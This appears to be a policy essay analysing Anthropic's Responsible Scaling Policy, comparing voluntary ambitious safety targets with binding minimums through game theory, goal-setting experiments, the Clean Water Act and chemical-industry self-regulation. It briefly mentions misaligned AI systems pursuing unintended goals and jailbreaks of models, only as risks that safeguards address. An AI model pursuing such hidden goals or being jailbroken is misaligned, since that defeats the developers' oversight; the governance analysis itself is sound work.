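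Karnofsky compares the new approach to running a five-kilometre race, in which he runs faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record. Psychologists have tested the general idea in experiments on goal-setting, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Anyone can judge whether a runner's goal is ambitious by looking at past times, but a company that has never tried to build a particular defence has no past results to compare its goal with. A runner can also succeed without beating anyone else, while a company protecting its model weights has to do better than the attacker. It could improve every year and still lose the weights to an intelligence service. Karnofsky partly accepts this, since he has never believed that RSPs alone could make the risk very low and hopes only that they will reduce it.

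Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, puts the rule into practice. For each goal, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved, whether those people thought it was feasible, and how the company might regret it. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. If it misses one, Karnofsky expects the company to be embarrassed, its leaders to be annoyed and employees' performance reviews to suffer. Anthropic (2026) says in the Roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

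### Who decides what counts as ambitious

A company that chooses its own achievable goals also chooses how ambitious to be. If it sets easy goals, outsiders will find it hard to object because they don't know what else it could have done.

The goals in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and modified goals, vary a lot in difficulty. One useful but not very ambitious goal, set in February 2026, was to write an internal report by 1 April on Anthropic's policies for retaining customers' data. Anthropic said it was "highly confident" that it would finish. Another goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in this goal and warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict.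 It also planned to judge the result itself, in a report comparing its findings with those of the outsiders.

These statements of confidence could help outsiders judge how ambitious the goals are, especially if Anthropic used numbers instead of words. Suppose a company gives each of ten goals a 60 per cent chance of success and then reaches all ten. If the goals are independent and the estimates are right, the chance of this is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. Observers could reasonably conclude that the goals were easier than the company had claimed. But this check needs a fairly long record, and it doesn't work if the company itself decides when a goal has been reached, as Anthropic does.

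GovAI accepts much of Karnofsky's reasoning but still raises this problem. Its two researchers disliked the new policy at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. They still complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or money for its Roadmap goals. Outsiders could check that promise more easily than they could judge the goals, although a company can spend a lot of money on an easy goal.

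### Whether outsiders can supply the pressure

Karnofsky himself raises another objection: "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing." The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, but doesn't require either to be good. Another company could copy the policy word for word and then publish a few pages with no substance.

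He answers that outsiders will compare what companies publish. He used to think companies would compete over the wording of their policies and that the wording would then improve their conduct. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do good work first, and their competitors to then feel pressure to match whatever parts of it the public can see.

This requires several companies to publish comparable documents. When GovAI reviewed Anthropic's new policy in early 2026, no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions to proceed with models in such a structured way. GovAI also feared that competitors would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

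Outsiders also need a way to know that the documents are complete. Anthropic removes some details from the public Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Amodei has conceded that the company's long reports on its models have the same problem, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). GovAI notes that the policy requires an independent review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report.

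Karnofsky would ideally have required reviews somewhat earlier, but he worries that a reviewer could criticise the company unfairly and that the company would struggle to defend itself without revealing secrets. He also thinks impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Amodei went further in September 2026 by promising to let embedded evaluators check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. These evaluators might also be able to tell whether a goal was easy, since they would see what the company could have attempted.

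Finally, a public target works only if somebody cares how the company's practices compare with it. Karnofsky concedes that the pressure on companies will depend on how worried people are about AI, and that responsible scaling policies work mostly through employees who take them seriously. Targets will therefore do least at the most careless companies. Karnofsky points out that such a company would also abandon a strict voluntary promise as soon as it became burdensome. That is a good reason to prefer ambitious targets to strict promises that nobody enforces, but not to prefer them to minimums that a regulator enforces.

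## The case for combining minimums and targets

A company can set both minimum requirements and ambitious targets. For example, it can guarantee that it will encrypt its model weights, publish a separate goal of making them safe from an intelligence service, and say which is which. Supporters of this approach want modest binding requirements that outsiders can enforce, along with demanding non-binding targets for the work nobody can yet guarantee.

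The labels matter because when a company mixes minimums and targets in one list, readers may mistake a target for a guarantee, as many did with Anthropic's old promise to pause. They may also see the company miss one difficult target and conclude that none of its promises count.

GovAI preferred Anthropic's decision to separate the two over the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

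### One row of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the main example of a layered AI safety policy. Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026 but still lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

The policy centers on a table of four capability thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI systems (ones with goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each threshold, the table lists Anthropic's own plan alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to follow the recommendations to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

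The row on automated research shows how much the two columns can differ. Its threshold covers AI systems that can replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat it as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

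Doubling the rate of progress is a high bar because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, two such years of progress fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Complete ambitious research projects on new ways to secure them | Make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing them |
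| Misuse by customers | Get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme | Make a strong argument that even well-resourced teams are unlikely to jailbreak the models reliably |
| Malicious insiders | Keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats | Make a strong argument that nobody inside, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe |
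| Dangerous goals in the models | Assess the models' behaviour systematically, and test whether the assessments work | Make a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic's plan consists mostly of work it will do, while the recommendations describe results a developer would have to demonstrate. That is partly reasonable, since a company controls its own work but not its attackers. But Anthropic could therefore carry out its entire plan and still fall well short of what it believes safety requires.

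Anthropic also expects to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and misaligned systems, but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to meet a recommendation if it doesn't mention expecting to.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a filing for the company's share offering. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done.

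By then Anthropic had finished much of its own plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the security projects and the jailbreak goal as complete by early October. The goal of monitoring all critical development work isn't due until January 2027. Three weeks before the filing, Anthropic had retired its alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals are useful, although it still assesses its models' alignment.

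Anthropic delayed its next model, although meeting the threshold did not oblige it to slow down. Pretraining, the first main stage of training, will start in January instead of November, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve weight security and alignment, both of which the industry recommendations cover. He could extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

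This is some evidence that a company may act on a demanding standard it isn't required to follow. It isn't strong evidence, because Amodei might have ordered the delay without any written standard, and he could have cancelled it without breaking the policy.

### Which duties are firm

Most of the firm commitments concern procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned models as eight claims and then discusses how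 the case could be wrong.

Outside review of heavily redacted reports is mandatory only for models that have crossed the automated research threshold, though the trust can also request it. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

Even after its November announcement, Anthropic could argue that the mandatory review doesn't apply yet. The duty applies once a particular model crosses the threshold, but the announcement was about the company's rate of progress, and Anthropic did not think its newest model had crossed.

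Anthropic has allowed more review than the policy requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. But reviewers may not be able to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

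The governance duties are more routine. Anthropic must appoint an officer to run the policy, let staff report violations anonymously, and show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must also pay an outsider to check whether it followed its main procedures. This check covers only procedure, so Anthropic could pass it without making its models any safer.

Anthropic's main firm promise about the safeguards themselves is to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. This sets the minimum at the company's current practice, which prevents backsliding but requires little that is new. The Paris Agreement on climate change similarly combines binding reporting duties with targets that each country chooses for itself.

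Even these duties are only as firm as a voluntary policy can make them. Anthropic's board can change them after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic covers legal requirements such as California's in separate documents. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can have both hard commitments and aspirational goals, but says "that only works if there are any hard commits and there aren't any".

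The objection goes slightly too far, because anyone could see if Anthropic failed to publish a Risk Report, and the company would have no good excuse. But it is right that Anthropic's promises are all still voluntary, even though the company has separated the modest ones from the demanding ones. Making the modest ones binding would take a regulator or a contract.

### Promises that depend on competitors

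In an appendix, Anthropic adds three promises that depend on what its competitors do:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead:** it has a model past the automated research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
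- **If its competitors are careful:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own work until it does.
- **If one competitor has a better safeguard:** Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

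The promise to be careful if competitors are careful can work without a fine in the earlier two-developer game. In that game, each developer gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0.

Suppose A and B can each sign a promise to be careful if the other signs, and to go fast otherwise. If both sign, both are careful and get 3. If only one signs, its promise to be careful doesn't take effect, so both go fast and get 1. Signing therefore gives each of them 3 instead of 1 if the other signs, and makes no difference if the other doesn't. Neither risks the 0 it could get by promising to be careful unconditionally.

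B could still sign and then secretly go fast, which would give it 4 while A was careful. Suppose A has a chance *q* of finding out early enough to go fast too, which would leave B with 1. B can then expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, from cheating. This is less than the 3 it gets from honesty only if *q* is more than one third. The threat of losing A's cooperation can deter B without a fine, but A still needs a good way to inspect what B is doing.

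Anthropic admits that it often won't know what its competitors are doing, so its default behavior matters a lot. GovAI notes that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which an escape clause let it lower, and now starts with weaker ones, which it strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both follow the newer rule and can't see what the other is doing, each could wait indefinitely for the other to go first.

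A third capable developer makes the arrangement more fragile. Suppose C can build equally powerful models, and any developer that is careful while another goes fast gets 0. A and B now promise to be careful only if C signs too. If C shares their preferences, it will sign, because refusing would start a race and leave it with 1 instead of 3.

But suppose C, like the sceptical version of B in the earlier game, gets 3 when everyone is fast and only 2 when everyone is careful. C refuses to sign, so the promises made by A and B never take effect. All three go fast, and A and B get 1 each although both were willing to be careful. Leaving C out of the agreement wouldn't help, since A and B would then get 0 each for being careful while C went fast.

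A and B could safely ignore C if it were far behind, which is why Anthropic counts only competitors that have such a model or soon will. Otherwise, someone has to penalize C for refusing to sign. C gains only 1 by refusing, so it would sign if refusing meant losing government contracts worth more than that.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's three promises don't cover the case where a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He thinks this is the most likely scenario, and it is the one C creates. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

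### The Clean Water Act

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 also combined modest commitments with demanding ones, but its modest commitments were legally enforceable. The Act set a national goal of ending the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985 and an interim goal of making waters clean enough for fish and swimmers by 1983, wherever attainable, with no penalty for missing either goal.

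The enforceable requirements applied to individual polluters. A factory or sewage works needed a permit to discharge pollutants through a pipe, and the permit limited the amount. The Environmental Protection Agency based the minimum limits for industry on what available technology could achieve. Factories had to match the "best practicable" technology by 1977, and later the "best available" technology that was economically achievable. Violators faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, and private citizens could sue them.

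The country missed the 1985 goal by a wide margin, and permits still allow factories and sewage works to discharge pollutants. Congress kept the enforceable limits but postponed several deadlines, giving some sewage works until 1988 to meet a treatment standard originally due in 1977.

In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, Keiser and Shapiro (2019) analysed 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites and found that the water had got cleaner. The share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001, but more than half of US river and stream miles still violated pollution standards.

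This doesn't show that the enforceable limits caused the improvement. Keiser and Shapiro's causal estimates are for a different part of the Act, its federal grants to city sewage works. They found that these grants, about $650 billion of spending, caused some of the decline in pollution. Making one mile of river fishable for a year cost around $1.5 million. A standard may do much more good if somebody also pays for the equipment needed to meet it.

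The 1985 goal still mattered because Congress tied it to the enforceable limits. The "best available" limits had to result in reasonable further progress towards ending discharges. The agency had to require an industry to eliminate its discharges if it found that the industry could do so with affordable technology. Federal limits for onshore oil and gas wells, for example, generally allow no discharge of waste water into rivers.

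Anthropic's policy has no comparable link between its layers. The closest is its promise to try to match a better safeguard, but only after a competitor adopts it. Anthropic could instead promise to make a recommended safeguard mandatory once an independent evaluator finds it feasible at a reasonable cost.

### Whether the optional layer becomes decoration

The main objection to layering is that a company will neglect whatever it labels optional. Mowshowitz argues that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, Anthropic will be unsafe by its own account whenever it does less. He agrees with the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations even when it is in the lead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

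He also worries that Anthropic no longer has a strong reason to stay able to pause. A company that promises its customers uninterrupted service and has no plan for withdrawing a model, for instance, may find a pause impractical when its leaders want one. Anthropic could address this fairly easily by making it a firm duty to prepare for a pause, without promising to pause.

Supporters reply that the demanding layer is useful even if it never stops a release, because it guides research and legislation. Anthropic's security projects illustrate the effect on research. Although they haven't made the company's weights safe from an intelligence service, they have produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could help reveal tampering. Anthropic has also built trial versions of highly isolated systems to find out how much they would slow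 its staff. Regulators would need to know this before requiring such systems.

Amodei describes another way for good practices to spread. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Recruits can give this reason only for a practice Anthropic has adopted, so a recommendation that no company follows won't help anyone recruit.

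The reply is more convincing for legislation, because a law can require every company to do what none will do alone. Anthropic wants third parties to eventually decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. In its Roadmap, it has promised a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026 and, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

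These documents could give lawmakers a useful starting point. But opponents of a strict law could also cite Anthropic's policy, because the company won't promise to follow its own recommendations if other companies don't. The recommendations will have had a practical effect if some of them become law or if Anthropic makes them firm commitments of its own.

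## Whether ambitious targets raise effort in experiments

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether a difficult goal makes people work harder. Economists have run others on whether people keep a promise to pay for something that benefits a whole group. Both matter for AI safety targets, because a target has to motivate the staff who do the work and get their company to accept a cost that competitors can avoid.

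### Difficult goals and "do your best"

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists behind goal-setting theory, compared specific, difficult goals with vaguer or easier ones. In a typical experiment, everyone gets the same simple task, such as solving anagrams. The researcher asks some people to reach a number that few can manage and the others to do their best. The people given a number usually solve more. Latham found the same with loggers, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Those told to cut down a specific number of trees did better than those told only to do their best, and Latham thought the number had turned a meaningless task into a game.

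Locke and Latham's 2002 review, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, reports analyses pooling many experiments, in which people given difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a difficult goal does better than 66 to 79 per cent of those told to do their best. Difficult goals beat easy ones by a similar margin, 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations.

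The comparison with "do your best" is a reason for companies to replace vague commitments, such as "We take security seriously", with specific ones. Only the comparison with easy goals supports making those commitments ambitious, because a minimum requirement can be just as specific as an ambitious target.

Locke and Latham wrote in 2006 that harder goals produce better performance as long as a person is committed to the goal, is able to reach it and has no conflicting goals. In their earlier review, they wrote that people also need feedback on their progress, and that announcing a goal publicly tends to strengthen commitment, which supports making targets public. The condition about ability fits Karnofsky's remark that he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

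An AI company trying to protect its model weights from an intelligence service meets these conditions poorly. Nobody knows whether it can protect them. It also wants to release models quickly, which conflicts with the goal, and its security team may never find out if a spy steals the weights.

### Goals that most people cannot reach

In management, a stretch goal is one that seems impossible. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested such goals with a realistic computer simulation of a start-up airline. Players set fares, hired staff and bought aircraft over ten simulated years, and played the simulation three times. Half got a moderate profit goal, based on the middle result in a trial run, and half got a stretch goal that only the top tenth had reached. In the first experiment, which used teams of managers, the goals were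 $60 million and $315 million. The second used students, who played alone and earned bonuses for meeting their goals.

Only 19 per cent of the teams and 13 per cent of the students with stretch goals reached them or came close. Stretch goals did not produce a statistically significant improvement in average or median profit in either experiment, but they made results much more uneven. Among students with stretch goals, the top fifth averaged $953 million and the rest $120 million.

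The students' commitment to their goals helps explain this. On a scale from 0 to 10, it started at 5.4 for those with stretch goals and 5.8 for those with moderate goals, a difference too small to mean much. By the third round it had fallen to 4.0 in the stretch group and risen to 6.1 in the moderate group. Students who fell far short of their goal cared less about it afterwards. Karnofsky described a similar loss of urgency at Anthropic over its higher security levels.

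This unevenness could help or harm AI safety, depending on the safeguard. If one developer invents a cheap defence against jailbreaks and the others copy it, that single success could make up for many failures. But weight security depends more on the weakest developer, because a thief only has to steal one sufficiently dangerous model. Stretch goals are therefore better suited to research whose results can spread than to protections that every company needs.

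Stretch goals help only organisations with strong recent results and resources to spare, according to a review of earlier research by See, Miller and Sitkin (2023), *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* About half the people in their survey said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year. An earlier theoretical paper, *The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011), argued that the organisations most attracted to these goals are those least able to bear the risk. A developer with a comfortable lead could spare engineers for an uncertain security project more easily than one struggling to catch up.

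### Side effects of goals

Even a goal that people can reach may do harm. In *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), four business school professors argued that managers prescribe goals too freely, and collected studies of the side effects:

- **Neglect of everything else.** Students asked to correct either the grammar or the content of a brochure were less likely to fix both than students asked to do their best.
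- **Quantity over quality.** People with difficult goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work sacrificed quality.
- **Cheating.** People with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had only just missed it.
- **Stopping early.** New York taxi drivers with a daily earnings goal went home sooner on rainy days, when they could have earned the most.

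The second result is worrying for a company that has to meet both a release date and a safety target, since the date is much easier to measure. The third is a reason not to let companies judge whether they have met their own goals. But minimum requirements can have some of the same effects. Ordóñez and colleagues cite research arguing that pollution standards lead companies to concentrate on the measured number and neglect the environment. A company that has met a minimum may also stop there, like a taxi driver who has reached the day's goal.

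They also describe a trick that would work well on a public list of safety goals. A chief executive who earns a bonus for each goal can choose some that are sure to be met and others so difficult that nobody intends to try. The list looks reasonably ambitious on average, but none of the goals makes anyone work harder.

Locke and Latham replied angrily. CBS News reported that they accused the four professors of relying too much on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship. They accepted that one experiment had linked goals to cheating, but asked whether this was typical. They pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

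Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that the finding was rare because few goal-setting experiments gave anyone a chance to cheat. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how common cheating is. They expect goals to do most harm where people's results depend on one another, monitoring is difficult and cheating is possible. They had not tested this prediction in real organisations, but all three conditions apply to frontier AI companies.

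### Pledges that others review

A person who works harder to reach a goal usually gets the credit or the bonus, but a company that pays for a safeguard may bear the whole cost while everyone else, including its competitors, shares the benefit. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied this problem in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. In their experiment, 195 German students in groups of five played a game modelled on the Paris Agreement, whose members review each other's progress.

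Each player received 20 poker chips, five worth 10 cents and fifteen worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each player 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe cost each player €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points.

Suppose a group has contributed 60 chips and one player is considering adding another, which costs €1. That chip would reduce each player's expected loss by 40 cents (2 per cent of €20) and pay each of them 5 cents. It is therefore worth €2.25 to the group but only 45 cents to the player, who loses 55 cents by contributing it. As in the earlier game with two developers, everyone does best if all contribute, but each player gains by contributing less.

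Players first proposed a group target, and the middle proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. They did not have to keep their pledges, but everyone could see what the others did. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect payouts.

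In all four versions, players pledged less than the target required and contributed less than they had pledged. A review after the pledges or at the end raised the average proposed target from 79 chips to about 92. Players pledged more when their group's target was higher.

The effect on contributions was much less certain. Players who knew they would be graded at the end showed the largest difference, contributing 19 per cent more than those without a review. That cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent, which would be valuable if it were reliable. But a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in nine if reviews had no effect. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect.

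The grades suggest that setting an ambitious target carries a risk. Before any contributions, players gave better grades for bigger pledges. At the end, when two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more tended to get the worse grade. This gives people a reason to keep their pledges, but also to make smaller ones.

Groups with higher targets contributed more, though this may be because cooperative people choose higher targets. The groups that failed completely averaged 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the most successful groups. When the other players saw this, they cut their own contributions. One uncooperative developer could have the same effect on an industry that relies on voluntary targets.

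### Common minimums and individual pledges

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared individual pledges with a common minimum in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. Groups of four negotiated how much to invest in a shared project, and the members differed in how much money they had and how much they stood to gain. In some groups, each member made an individual pledge. In others, each member proposed a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined the negotiation. A third set of groups tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each member. The researchers ran every version with and without enforcement.

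The table gives the average amounts as percentages of what would have been best for the group. The averages include members who stayed out of the negotiation.

| | Promised, with enforcement | Invested, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual pledges** | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| **Common minimum** | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |
| **Separate amount for each member** | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |

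Of these results, the row for individual pledges is the closest to a direct test of minimum requirements against ambitious targets. When nobody enforced the pledges, people promised much more than when they were enforced (65 per cent instead of 40) but invested less (34 per cent instead of 45).

Even without enforcement, the common minimum produced more investment than enforced individual pledges, 52 per cent against 45. To see why, suppose each €1 invested returns 40 cents to each of the four members. Someone who invests an extra €1 alone loses 60 cents. But if the member with the lowest proposal raises it by €1, and the others had already proposed at least the new amount, all four invest another €1. Each gets back €1.60 and gains 60 cents. Proposing a high minimum also carries little risk, because nobody has to invest more than the lowest proposal among the members who join.

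Negotiating a separate amount for each member mostly failed because people couldn't agree. With enforcement, only 43 per cent of these negotiations succeeded. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four members identical, negotiating separate amounts worked as well as negotiating a common minimum, so a common minimum seems to help mainly when the parties differ. AI companies differ a lot in wealth, in the models they build and in how dangerous they think those models are.

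One reluctant member can lower the common minimum for everyone. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that countries start with a club of major powers that want a meaningful carbon price, then bring in the rest with aid and border taxes. AI developers could start the same way, but a capable developer outside the club could still take the lead while the members were being careful.

### What carries over to companies in a race

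The goal-setting experiments apply best to a company whose leaders have already decided to pay for a safeguard. A specific, difficult but reachable goal could help its teams work together, as Karnofsky thinks the third safety level did for Anthropic's classifiers. Experiments with loggers and anagram tasks are little evidence of whether the leaders will keep paying when a competitor catches up, but the group games resemble that decision more closely.

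The games still differ from a race between companies in ways that could change the results. Students played for small sums over an hour or two and could see exactly what everyone had contributed. Developers see little of each other's safeguards, so they can more easily break a promise unnoticed. But a company that breaks a promise may lose staff or customers, which matters much more than a bad grade from a stranger.

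A company also keeps more of the benefit from some safeguards than a player kept from a chip. Securing model weights protects the company's own investment, so the company has a reason to pursue a demanding security target even if nobody enforces it. Delaying a dangerous model mostly protects other people and gives competitors time to catch up. The experiments give much less reason to trust a voluntary target for delay, and support a common minimum instead.

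Such a minimum works best as a single number that every company can compare, like a carbon price. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next would qualify, but a requirement to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe would not, because each company could decide for itself what counts as strong.

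## Compliance with environmental and labour codes

Chemical companies and clothing brands were making public safety promises decades before AI companies were, and researchers have often been able to measure their later behaviour. The share of companies that kept their promise can be a badly misleading measure, because companies usually have a say in what they promise.

In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that countries mostly comply with treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that countries choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school orchestra that has lost three quarters of its rehearsals but makes as few mistakes as before. This could be because rehearsals are useless, or because the orchestra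 has switched to easier music.

They suggested also looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties are more tempting to break. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if the punishment lasts two periods. A cut of about 37 per cent survives only if the punishment lasts forever, and no punishment of this kind can support a deeper cut.

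Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the argument applies to companies too. If a company spends little to keep a promise, keeping it for years is weak evidence that it would keep an expensive one.

### Ten firms and two standards

Suppose ten firms each have a protection level of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator could set a binding minimum of 40, which nine firms meet while one stays at 30. Or the industry could adopt a voluntary target of 80, which one firm reaches, while four rise to 50 and five stay at 30.

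| | Binding minimum of 40 | Voluntary target of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms that comply** | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Average protection** | 39 | 43 |
| **Firms still at 30** | 1 | 5 |

The minimum has a much better compliance rate, but the target produces a higher average. The four firms that stopped at 50 missed the target, but each improved twice as much as any firm that met the minimum.

Which result is better depends on how the harm happens. If the firms all pollute one river, the total matters most, so the target is better. For the theft of model weights, the weakest firms matter most. Suppose a thief tries to steal from all ten firms and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding against each firm at 30, but no chance against the others. The chance of a theft is then 10 per cent under the minimum and 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, under the target.

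The regulator can also concentrate on the one firm that broke the minimum and penalise it. If that firm complies, the weakest protection in the industry rises to 40. Nobody has grounds to penalise the five firms that ignored the target.

These numbers are invented, and a target that raised every firm to at least 50 would beat this minimum on both counts. The real programmes are useful mainly because they show what the least careful companies do when nobody forces them to improve.

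### Responsible Care

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public turned against the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had six codes containing more than 100 management practices but didn't set emission levels. Companies chose their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that didn't comply but had never done so.

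King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Companies in the programme polluted more than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its progress sped up after 1990 because companies outside the programme improved faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before.

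When King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left the programme, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that changed status, so it could easily have missed an effect. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed members' progress, but more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

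Another possibility is that the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, and would have lagged behind the others with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants, which could make the company more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. In an earlier draft, they gave the example that local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but shouldn't by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

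After this correction, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so this was like losing three to four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The method assumes that companies don't spread cleaner technology between their plants. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis.

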